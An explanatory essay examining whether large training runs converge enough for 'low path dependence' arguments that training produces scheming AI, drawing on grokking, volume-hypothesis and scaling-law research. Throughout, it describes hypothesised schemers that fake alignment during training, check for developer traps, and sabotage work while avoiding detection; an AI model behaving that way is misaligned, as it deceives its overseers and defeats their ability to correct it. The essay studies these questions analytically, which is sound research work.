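# Whether frontier training runs converge far enough for low path dependence arguments about scheming

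## What do low path dependence arguments for scheming say about training length?

A scheming AI system gives its developers the answers and actions they reward in training so that it can keep its own goals or gain power later. AI safety researchers also call this deceptive alignment. The worry is what the system will do after training, once it has a real chance to act on those goals.

Some researchers argue that training is likely to produce schemers, whatever route it takes, because there are so many possible schemers or because schemers' goals are simpler. These arguments work only if training goes on long enough, or in the right way, for the route to stop mattering.

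A modern AI model is a neural network, a large formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start random. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the ones they want, and lower it by gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch. In symbols, each step changes w to w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the batch, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In reinforcement learning, a later stage for most large models, developers score the model's own outputs and the updates raise the score, but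 the weights still move in small steps.

More than one network can reach the same low loss. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the edited transcript of a talk, illustrates this with an example from the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, then shown the same forms with the colours swapped. It could have learned to classify by colour or by form, since both rules fit the training data perfectly, but in practice it classifies by colour. Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce one model rather than another when both fit the training data equally well.

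Schemers pose a harder version of the same problem. In another of Cotra's analogies, a child inherits a business and looks for someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want only to please, and some want control of the company for their own ends. The schemers interview as well as the honest candidates because doing so is part of their plan. A scheming model likewise behaves in training just as an aligned one would, so developers can't tell the two apart by observing their behavior there. Hubinger argues that if both kinds of model fit the data, inductive bias determines which one developers get.

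### Two worlds

Nobody understands the inductive biases of large networks very well, so Hubinger considers two accounts of them and asks how likely scheming is under each.

If path dependence is high, different training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each happened to learn first. Predicting the outcome then requires knowing which structures must exist before others can form, how many changes a given kind of model requires, and how much each change improves performance. If path dependence is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. The reasoning is that a network has so many weights, and so many directions to move in, that training can in effect reach every solution with minimal loss, and it ends at the one its inductive biases favour most.

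Hubinger cited evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he noted that copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalise quite differently after fine-tuning on identical data, and that reinforcement learning runs with the same set-up can succeed or fail by luck. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a small network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then converges on the exact rule. He also cited experiments by Chris Mingard and collaborators in which gradient descent found particular solutions about as often as random sampling of well-performing networks would. Asked to choose, he leaned "a little bit towards low path dependence" but considered both realistic possibilities. He also allowed that high and low path dependence are ends of a continuum, in which case one might have to interpolate between the arguments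 for each.

Hubinger expects scheming whether path dependence is high or low, though for different reasons. In the high path dependence story, a model first picks up rough stand-ins for the goal its developers intend, such as "go right" in a game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen. Meanwhile it learns about the world, and eventually about the fact that it is in training. Hubinger argues that the easiest improvement for gradient descent to find is then to make a stand-in goal long-term. A model whose long-term goal is to get gold coins, and which understands its situation, will do whatever training rewards so that it can collect coins later. Its performance jumps, and after that training puts little pressure on the model to change the goal it happened to have. This story requires these events to happen in a certain order, but it doesn't require training to approach any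 limit.

### Counting, simplicity and speed

The low path dependence version ignores the order of events and compares finished models. Hubinger assumes that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want, because the tasks are hard and varied enough and the developers have added enough examples that expose misunderstandings. He describes three kinds of model that meet this standard, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, in which God is looking for people who follow the Bible.

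An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in, like Jesus Christ, who follows the Bible because he wants what God wants. A corrigibly aligned model has only a pointer to the goal and works out its content from what it knows of the world, like Martin Luther, who studied the Bible in order to obey it. A deceptively aligned model has some long-term goal of its own and behaves well because that serves it, like Blaise Pascal, who would rather be doing mathematics but follows the Bible to avoid hell. All three are assumed to perform perfectly in training, so performance does not distinguish them.

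There is essentially one way to be a Christ, since the goal has to match exactly. There are more ways to be a Luther, because different pointers can lead to equivalent texts. There are a huge number of Pascals, because the model can care about paperclips, stamps or almost anything else, so long as it cares over the long term and sees that playing along serves that goal. This is the counting argument, that schemers are likely because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Hubinger puts it in terms of bits, where one bit is the information that halves a set of possibilities. A class that fills 1/2^k of the space of models takes k bits to specify, so training has fewer bits to fix if the class is large. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a similar argument and notes that it depends on the premise that individual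 models are about equally likely to come out of training.

The simplicity argument holds that schemers are likely because their goals take less information to specify. Suppose a model consists of a world model, an optimiser that finds ways to reach a goal, and an objective, which is the goal itself. Then, roughly,

complexity of the model = complexity of the world model + complexity of the optimiser + complexity of the objective.

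All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and the same planning skill, so the first two terms cancel. The third term has to specify the entire training objective for the internally aligned model, the simplest pointer that always leads to that objective for the corrigibly aligned model, and only the simplest long-term goal for the schemer. The schemer's goal stays equally simple however complicated the developers' wishes become, so for a complicated enough objective the schemer is the simplest of the three. Hubinger compares only the simplest model of each kind, arguing that this approximates the whole class well under a bias towards simplicity. He offers the three parts as a concrete picture to reason with and does not insist that real networks divide so neatly.

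An audience member asked Hubinger how a schemer could be simple when it has to pursue its own goal and also imitate the developers' goal. Hubinger answered that the extra work happens when the model runs and need not take up room in the weights. A schemer can use its general knowledge to work out what training rewards each time it needs to.

But that work takes computation, which is the basis of the speed argument against schemers. Before it can act, a schemer has to get from "I want gold coins" to "so for now I should do what training rewards". An aligned model can skip that step. Carlsmith adds that a schemer also has to check whether the moment has come to break away, without falling into a trap set by the developers. If it sabotages their work while still under supervision, it also has to avoid getting caught. He guesses that all this extra computation outweighs whatever advantage a schemer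 gets from having a simpler goal.

Hubinger doubts that a bias towards fast computation will prevent scheming. His main evidence is a curve showing how error changes with network size in language models that translate. As the networks grow, error on the training data falls to nearly zero, and error on new data is highest when a network is barely large enough to reach that point. He concludes that a strong preference for minimal computation makes models generalise badly, and that developers who want capable models will move away from it. The inference is loose because the curve varies network size, which is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a model does on a given input.

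On this account, training leads to schemers by default. Hubinger doesn't specify how strong the bias against honest models is, but says that its size matters a lot. If it is 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, a modest change to the training process might overcome it. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign the process completely.

### What counts as path dependence

Each of the two worlds is really a bundle of claims. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details and dynamics of its training. In other words, it is how far the finished model depends on the course of training and not only on the data, the objective and the optimiser's general preferences. They then break it into eight questions:

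- How much do the final models differ when developers repeat a run with new random seeds?
- How much do they differ after small changes to the set-up, as when two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe?
- Do the differences fall into a few distinct clusters, or along a spectrum?
- Does a model that enters a cluster early stay in it to the end, even after a small nudge?
- How well does an inspection of the half-trained model predict the finished one?
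- How far do early interventions, such as a little human feedback, change the result?
- Do circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular computation) survive from early training, or do later ones wipe them out?
- Does the inductive bias have a closed form, meaning a rule that ranks two finished networks by inspection, without retracing how training built them?

The counting and simplicity arguments depend most directly on the last item, because they are attempts at such a rule. Agreement between runs is weaker support than it seems because, as Carlsmith notes, every run might reach the same result and that result might still depend partly on the order in which gradient descent had to build it.

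Hebbar and Hubinger group the eight together because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". Carlsmith declines to assume that, and thinks the grouping confuses the issue. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expected some training processes to be path dependent and others not. That seems right, and it makes the question more tractable, since one can ask just whether the way developers train their largest models is path dependent.

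### Where training length comes in

In one diagram in Hebbar and Hubinger's post, a network can end up with feature C or feature D, depending on what it learned earlier. A longer run might have switched it from one to the other, but training stops first. They label this case high path dependence. In another diagram, which they label low path dependence, a new component, E, arrives late in training and destroys both C and D, along with any safety property that had seemed stable until then. The same network trained on the same data could fit either diagram, depending on when training stopped.

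Carlsmith argues that "enough training" with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version of gradient descent, which works on small random batches, always ends at the same kind of model, whichever route it took. This assumes that SGD favours that kind over the others in a direct comparison, and that a space with so many dimensions always offers some way to reach it. The change could go in either direction. Continued training might turn a schemer into a model that simply seeks reward, which is faster because it doesn't have to reason about a scheme. Or it might turn a reward seeker into a schemer, which can have a simpler goal.

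Training must first run long enough for the model to fit the training data. Hubinger says in a footnote that he assumes the model's behaviour converges in training, and that the open question is whether different runs also converge on the same algorithm. Converging on the same algorithm may take longer. Carlsmith mentions epoch-wise double descent, in which a network gets every training example right but does badly on new ones, then improves on those as training continues. One explanation is that the additional training gives the inductive biases "more time to work".

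For scheming, there is only a toy calculation. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every honest one, and supposes that each step of gradient descent at least halves the space of goals. An advantage for honest models worth 100 steps of training would then offset the greater number of schemer-like goals, and a very large run may have more than a million steps. He says he made up the ratio, but the halving looks like the shakier assumption. A step that only lowers the loss doesn't separate models with equal loss. The result therefore depends on how fast inductive bias separates them, which the example doesn't estimate.

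It is unclear whether full convergence would make scheming more or less likely. On Hubinger's ranking, training favours a schemer, so a run that fully converges would produce one. Carlsmith guesses that a direct comparison favours other models, because schemers have to do additional reasoning. He also guesses that the path matters in practice, and that a schemer is most likely to arise if training hits on a schemer-like goal early and then locks it in. If these guesses are right, longer training might make scheming less likely.

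A later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, still uses counting, simplicity and speed, but only as "implicit priors", considerations that make some motivations more likely than others alongside the pressure to score well. Its author does not expect training to push that pressure to the limit. Even after reinforcement learning, current language models still owe much of their behaviour to pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Many probably never try some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward, so training never reinforces those tricks.

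Whether the low path dependence case applies to real systems therefore depends on how much text developers train on, when they lower the learning rate, how long they continue reinforcement learning and which checkpoint they release. Hubinger and Carlsmith both leave open whether those decisions result in enough training for the case to apply.

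## What exactly would have to converge?

Developers usually say a run has converged when its loss has levelled off and further training would barely lower it. Low path dependence arguments about scheming need more than this loss convergence, and "converged" can also mean two other conditions.

Settling among equals means that training has finished selecting among models with the same loss. Most training processes favour some models for reasons other than low loss, such as having small weights. The condition holds once these biases have had their full effect. A model that has stopped changing may not meet it, because training may have stopped at the first low-loss solution it reached.

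The last condition is that neither more training nor a different route through training would change the model's dispositions, meaning what it would do on inputs unlike those in the training data. This is the condition that matters for safety, since schemers and honest models differ only in what they would do outside training.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and outputs ax + by, where x is an object's colour and y its form, each coded as +1 or −1. In the training data, colour and form always agree, and the developers want the output to match them. With squared error, the loss is

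L = (a + b − 1)²

so any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of zero. The loss depends only on the sum, so gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount, and the difference a − b never changes. A run that starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A run that starts at a = 0 and b = 0.8 ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

Both runs reach zero loss. But if the developers show the models an object with colour +1 and form −1, the first outputs 0.8 and the second −0.8. The first goes by colour and the second by form, and further training on the same data will never make them agree.

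Now add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The update becomes

w → (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. The difference a − b now shrinks too, but slowly. If η and λ are both 0.01, the sum a + b gets 99% of the way to its final value in about 113 steps, and a − b takes about 46,000 steps to fall by 99%. In the end both runs arrive at roughly a = b = 0.5. Someone watching only the loss would have declared them finished more than 45,000 steps too early.

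Two runs can each reach a model that training favours among those that fit equally well, and still end up with different dispositions. Suppose the developers replace weight decay with a penalty on |a| + |b|, another common regulariser (a term that favours some models for reasons other than fit). The penalty is the same for a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 as for a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so training doesn't favour either, and the two runs still differ on the mixed object. Dispositions can also converge while weights differ. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not its output for any input.

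In small language models too, the loss can converge while other properties still differ. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models of up to 730 million parameters on artificial text. Because they knew the process that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss. After the loss had converged close to that minimum, further training hardly changed it but kept improving the models as starting points for other tasks, such as classifying parts of a sentence's grammar. They also added a second objective designed to hurt performance on those tasks, which produced models that did worse despite having the same loss, so the loss alone didn't determine what the models had learned internally. Liu and colleagues considered this degree of loss convergence too expensive to reach at the time for real text on a large scale.

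### What can move a model between equals?

In Hubinger's set-up, schemers and honest models have the same loss, like the different solutions with a + b = 1. The gradient of the loss is zero at the minimum, so it doesn't push a model from one kind to the other. Only regularisation and the noise from small random batches can do that.

In the high path dependence half of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger accepts that gradient descent stops changing a schemer's goal, "at least except for regularization updates". He treats that exception as too weak to matter. In the low path dependence story, something has to select the simplest of the tied models regardless of how training reached them. The tie is the same in both stories, so they differ in how much effect the tie-breakers have before training ends.

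Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analysed how fast batch noise selects among minimal-loss models when the learning rate η is very small. A run gets close to the set of minimal-loss models in about 1/η steps. After that, random batches keep pushing it slightly off the set and the gradient keeps pulling it back. The random pushes average to zero, but because the loss surface curves, they cause a steady drift along the set of about η² per step. It therefore takes about 1/η² steps to move a meaningful distance along the set. If η is 0.001, and ignoring constants, a run needs a thousand steps to get close to the set and a million to move meaningfully along it. When the noise comes from random errors in the labels, the drift leads to flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

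This calculation is for plain SGD with tiny steps, whereas developers usually train large models with more elaborate optimisers and larger steps. It also applies only within a connected set of solutions. If a region of higher loss separates schemers from honest models, noise has to carry the run across it, and Li and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η. At small learning rates, no run would last that long. So it matters a lot whether training can in effect reach every minimal-loss solution, as in Hubinger's picture. Experiments that found low-loss paths between separately trained networks give this picture some support, although they weren't about networks with different goals.

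The tie might also be only approximate. A schemer that uses some of its computation for scheming might predict or plan slightly worse than an honest model of the same size. The loss gradient would then favour the honest model, and convergence in loss would do more to determine which of the two training produces. But this would also weaken the counting and simplicity arguments, which are about choosing between models that perform equally well.

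### Grokking

The path a training run takes can stop mattering if late training replaces whatever formed early. This replacement requires a long run, and grokking is the standard example of it.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In their best-known run, the task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and the network was trained on half of the table. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right.

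The delay depended on how much data the network trained on. For one operation, when the training data covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With more data, performance on training and unseen examples improved closer together in time. A long run doesn't always replace the early solution, though, because for some operations, including x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the steps allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

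*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens inside such a network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations and reads off the answer, and it does this at five different frequencies. Having identified these frequencies, the researchers could then remove them from earlier versions of the network. If that barely hurt a version's performance on the training data, that version was still relying on memorised answers.

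Training went through three phases. For the first 1,400 passes over the data, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit for the rotation method grew, but performance on new pairs remained poor. Performance on new pairs jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, after weight decay removed the memorised answers. Both methods fit the training data, but the rotation method does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The decay was strong, shrinking each weight by 0.1% per step, enough to reduce a weight that got no other updates to about 1% of its size over the last phase alone.

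Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, so developers may not need to add a tie-breaker explicitly. Nanda and colleagues mention the proposal that a quirk of the optimiser acts as a hidden regulariser. Another possibility is that the models never had exactly equal loss. Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) suggests that once the training loss has fallen to a certain value, the network can lower it further only by learning the right features. If so, the loss itself drives the late change, and grokking is weaker evidence about which model training produces when several have equal loss.

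The more common account of grokking is still a competition between circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a memorising circuit competing with a generalising one, and the two differ in how efficiently they use weights under weight decay. It notes that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. This is good evidence for low path dependence in these networks, because the result depends on the current balance between the circuits, even when the network started with the circuit that loses.

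*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks that generalise late differ from those that generalise early. It kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and changed the scale of the initial weights, so that some networks grokked and others learned steadily. One task was modular addition. The other, from physics, was to classify a 16 by 16 grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as being in an ordered or a disordered phase.

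Both routes led to the same features. In the magnet task, every neuron in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets disagree. In modular addition, both kinds of network used the rotation frequencies. In a conference talk, *Same features, different encodings*, the physicists presented the work as a study of path dependence and reported the same agreement in a third task, the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They also reported that the time to grok appeared to follow a power law in the strength of weight decay, across a range of more than ten thousand to one.

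The routes did affect how compactly the networks stored those features. Manning-Coe and colleagues measured this by deleting the smallest weights and seeing how fast accuracy fell. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks were about five times as compressible as grokked ones. In the most extreme case, deleting 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%. The difference depended on details such as batch size, and the magnet task showed no clear pattern like it.

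These results give mixed support to the low path dependence case. The features were the same whichever way the networks learned them, so dispositions may converge even when the weights don't. But the simplicity argument assumes that training finds the model that takes the least information to specify, and the networks that trained longest before generalising were not the most compact. Deleting weights measures that information only roughly, and it is unclear whether a model's goal would behave more like a feature or like an encoding.

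All of these networks were tiny, with a few layers, and each learned a single exact rule or simple classification. Most trained for thousands of passes over a few hundred or a few thousand examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Grokking therefore depends on the set-up, and long training doesn't always produce it. Pretraining usually gives the model new text at almost every step, which leaves much less scope for the memorised solution that grokking replaces.

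Another difference is that developers can see grokking happen, because performance on held-out examples jumps. If late training replaced an honest model with a schemer, or the reverse, performance on held-out examples of the usual kind wouldn't change, since both models would get them right.

### How much of weight space each function fills

Path dependence could also be low without long training. Suppose we repeatedly draw a network's weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Some functions will turn up far more often than others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. If gradient descent finds functions in about the same proportions, then the volume of weight space that each function fills largely determines which function training produces, as soon as the network fits the data.

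Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this. For a function f that fits the training set S, the probability under random sampling is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights produce f, and P(S) is the chance that they produce any function that fits S. The researchers compared this with how often SGD actually arrived at f. Drawing weights until some fit would have taken far too long, so they estimated the first probability with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

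In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They counted two networks as the same function if they labelled all 100 test images the same way, so about 10³⁰ functions could fit the training data. Across up to a million training runs, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results. Random sampling favoured the same functions, and a function's probability under training was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under random sampling.

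Each run stopped as soon as a full pass produced no training errors. Training for another 64 passes with a different optimiser gave a similar match. The order in which networks discover things may still matter here, but volume seems to predict how it matters. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, where a search tends to find common structures first and doesn't have to reach a steady state.

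The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under gradient descent, so gradient descent usually ended at a function that random sampling had not produced. They think this is because the noisy labels weakened the bias towards a few simple functions. Volume predicts the outcome well only when the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training.

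The size of the gap in volume between schemers and honest models therefore matters again. A factor of ten is a little over three bits. If gradient descent tracked volume that closely for motives as well as digits, even a 10-bit advantage for schemers would probably affect which kind of model training produces. If it tracked volume as loosely as it did with the noisy labels, a 10-bit advantage might have little effect, though one of 10,000 bits might still determine the outcome.

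Later experiments found that gradient descent adds a bias. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein guessed weights until a network made no training errors. The guessed networks did worse on new examples than networks trained with SGD, but guessing was feasible only with training sets of up to 32 examples. Other researchers used more data and found support for the volume explanation.

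*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) partly reconciles these results. The study restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. In one network trained on 30 images of digits, the typical random solution got 28.5% of test images right, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 81.7%. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training data grew, but at 600 images it was still 5 to 14 percentage points in every set-up tested.

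A frontier model trains on vastly more data than this, so if the trend continues, the amount of data might explain most of what the model learns, though not necessarily its motives. If schemers and honest models both fit the training data perfectly, the data doesn't help distinguish them, so a huge training set may be no more informative here than a tiny one.

The experiments also differ greatly from language model training. In the most similar of Mingard and colleagues' tests, an older type of network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 45,000 reviews for training and 50 for testing. Random sampling "conditioned on a perfect fit" has no direct equivalent in pretraining, because a text can continue in many ways and no model predicts every word. In the image experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images. Two networks that agreed on all 100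 test images would count as the same function even if they behaved very differently on other kinds of input, which is where a schemer would differ from an honest model.

### Does a preferred minimum make the route irrelevant?

One commenter on Hubinger's argument objected that path independence doesn't follow from the claim that training reaches minimal loss and then moves to a preferred minimum. The commenter contrasted two rules. Under one, training minimises the loss and uses its other preferences only to break ties. Under the other, it finds the best trade-off between the two, which amounts to minimising

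L(w) + λR(w)

where R measures whatever the training process disfavours, such as complexity. The commenter thought that a low path dependence analysis needs the trade-off. If preferences only break ties, a model that has memorised every quirk of the training data beats a much simpler model with slightly higher loss. The commenter concluded that Hubinger had really described a weak inductive bias, under which a model wouldn't generalise at all.

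That conclusion goes too far, since grokked networks fit their training data almost perfectly and still generalise. But the distinction is useful. Weight decay acts throughout training and trades slightly higher loss for smaller weights. In the two-weight example, it leaves a + b at about 0.9975 instead of 1. Under such a trade-off, training doesn't automatically select the simplest model, because a small difference in loss can outweigh a difference in simplicity, or the other way round.

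The same commenter doubted that Hubinger's assumptions produce path dependence in the other story. If each step lowers the loss on the whole data set, the order of the data makes no difference. Real training uses small batches, so order can have some effect, and runs can also start from different weights, as in the two-weight example.

Another forum exchange was about whether a shared end state is enough. One participant trained a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, on toy data. When the absolute size of the weights was penalized for only the first 100 or so steps, the network learned a different boundary between the classes from the one it learned with no penalty at all. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. Similarly, switching off weight decay partway through the two-weight example would freeze a − b at whatever value it had reached.

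One participant argued that training could be highly path dependent even if nearly every random start led to the same result. If only one start in 10¹⁵ led anywhere else, a simple intervention could still supply the roughly 50 bits needed to get there. A second participant accepted that this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference to runs that nobody steers. A third suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours.

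Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. Knowing where nearly all runs of a recipe end up is enough to predict whether it produces schemers, but for preventing scheming, it matters more whether a brief intervention could change where a run ends up. Even if almost every ordinary run produced a schemer, such an intervention might prevent it, provided that later training didn't undo the effect, as weight decay undoes memorisation in grokking.

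## How far from a minimum do pretraining runs stop?

The networks in the grokking experiments saw the same examples many times. In pretraining, developers have usually had enough text to show the model nearly all of it only once. This is called single-epoch training (an epoch is one pass over the data), and it changes what it means for a run to reach a minimum.

### Text that never comes back

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero.

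No model can achieve zero loss on new text, because text isn't predictable enough. Suppose a sentence continues with "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. The best a model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Memorising one copy of the sentence would lower the loss on that copy, but only if the model saw it again. In single-epoch training it doesn't, so each batch is in effect a test on unseen text.

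A pretrained model never fits its data exactly, so training never reaches a set of zero-loss solutions. Hubinger's low path dependence argument assumes such a set, because it compares models that all perform perfectly. The drift that Li and colleagues analysed also begins only once a run is close to the set of minimal-loss models. Developers stop pretraining runs while the loss is still falling, so any factors that favour one equal-loss model over another always operate alongside the pressure to reduce loss.

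Models can still tie in loss. If the labels in the two-weight example contained random errors, the loss would never reach zero, but it would still depend only on a + b, so gradient descent would leave a − b unchanged. A schemer and an honest model that give every text the same probabilities are also tied at any level of loss. One can therefore restate the counting and simplicity arguments as claims about the models that share whatever loss the run reached. But if the tie is only approximate, the gradient acts on the difference throughout the run.

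### Batch noise in a single pass

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (*Beyond Implicit Bias*, 2023) tested whether batch noise, one of the two tie-breakers, still matters when the data is always new.

They compared small batches, which are noisy, with large ones. They trained one image classifier on a synthetic set of five million pictures, another on the ImageNet photographs, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text. ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so they imitated fresh data by altering its pictures over ten epochs. They plotted the loss against the number of steps, not the number of examples, so the comparison didn't account for small batches using fewer examples per step.

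When the data repeated, the large-batch runs led at first but then plateaued, and the noisier small-batch runs produced better models. Other researchers had found the same thing, which is why many people consider batch noise a useful inductive bias. With fresh data, the small-batch advantage disappeared, and larger-batch runs had lower loss at any given step.

Noisier runs might have higher loss because they went somewhere different and worse, or because they followed the same path less accurately. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues started a run with small batches and switched to large ones partway through. The loss dropped sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as in a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time. Switching from large batches to small ones had the opposite effect. The networks' outputs also became similar once the noise levels matched,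 though their weights didn't. The researchers' "golden path" hypothesis is that noise makes a run wobble around the path that noiseless gradient descent would take, without sending it down another.

They also proved a simple version of the hypothesis. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is random with an average of zero, the average position of many noisy runs is exactly that of the noiseless run. In the two-weight example, individual runs might wander along the line of equal solutions, but batch noise would not push them towards any particular point on it.

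This result partly supports and partly weakens the case for low path dependence. It supports the case because a run's history of batch noise seems to leave little trace once the noise is gone. It weakens the case because it removes one of the two forces that were supposed to choose among tied models. If batch noise has no lasting effect on which model single-epoch training selects, training for longer won't cause the noise to favor the simplest or flattest one. Weight decay, the other force, remains, and Vyas and colleagues found that it can still improve models even when no training example is repeated.

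However, the experiments measured ordinary loss and outputs in small networks. A divergence between training runs that affected only how a model acts in rare situations would barely have changed either measurement. The hypothesis also covers only batch noise, so the random starting weights might still matter.

### When developers repeat text

Single-epoch training is a simplification of what developers do now. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes unusually full accounts of its training runs, mentions epoch counts for its data in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Where a document existed both as plain text and in a version with images, the company kept the version with images and gave it the larger of the two versions' epoch counts. So some documents can appear several times, though the report doesn't give the counts. DeepSeek also removed much of the text written by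 other AI models because it considered most of it a rewording of existing information, and therefore "implicit duplication". By that standard, a run can repeat information even if no document appears twice.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training for up to four epochs on the same text was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. The gains from further repetition faded quickly. If a second or third pass over a text improves a model about as much as new text would, the model can't have fitted that text exactly on the first pass.

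Heavier repetition of training data may become common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that each year the computing power spent on pretraining grows about fourfold, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. They studied an extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computing power.

With the standard recipe, a network with 300 million parameters began to overfit when the researchers repeated the text too many times, meaning its loss on new text rose. Larger networks overfitted too. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The two largest networks, with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, did best with eight epochs and a weight decay of 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1. The two smaller networks did best with 16 epochs and somewhat less decay.

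If frontier developers adopted this recipe, pretraining would look more like the grokking experiments, with repeated data and strong pressure toward small weights. Training would then select more strongly among models that fit about equally well. DeepSeek still uses a weight decay of 0.1 for most of its weights, and with 45 trillion tokens it has much less need to repeat data.

Even the stronger recipe didn't make separate runs agree. Kim and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged their predictions. Averaging three networks of 300 million parameters gave a lower loss than the researchers' estimate for a single network of unlimited size. Averaging can't help if the networks all make the same predictions, so they must have learned different things from the same text. Varying only the order of the data or only the starting weights gave most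 of the benefit. These networks saw less than one token of distinct text per parameter, which is very little, and they might have differed less with more text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that repetition and weight decay are enough to stop the path of training from affecting what a network learns.

### How much loss is left?

Developers have mostly chosen how long to train based on what gives the lowest loss for their money, which doesn't require a run to converge. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a fixed amount of computing power to train very large models and stop well before convergence. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should use more text per parameter, about 20 tokens. They followed this ratio with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter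 model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss at the end of training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. If a model of fixed size trained on more and more new text, its loss would approach E + A/N^α, so the third term estimates how far above that limit the loss was when a run stopped.

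The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. It turned out that the software that produced the original fit had itself stopped before it converged. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the size term comes to about 0.082 nats and the data term to about 0.075, for a total loss of 1.97. It makes sense that the two terms are close. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, and at the best split of a fixed budget, a small shift from one to the other changes nothing. That happens when

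α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Since α and β are nearly equal, the two terms are too. A developer who follows this rule therefore stops training when more text could still reduce the loss about as much as a bigger model could, and would waste money by training to convergence instead.

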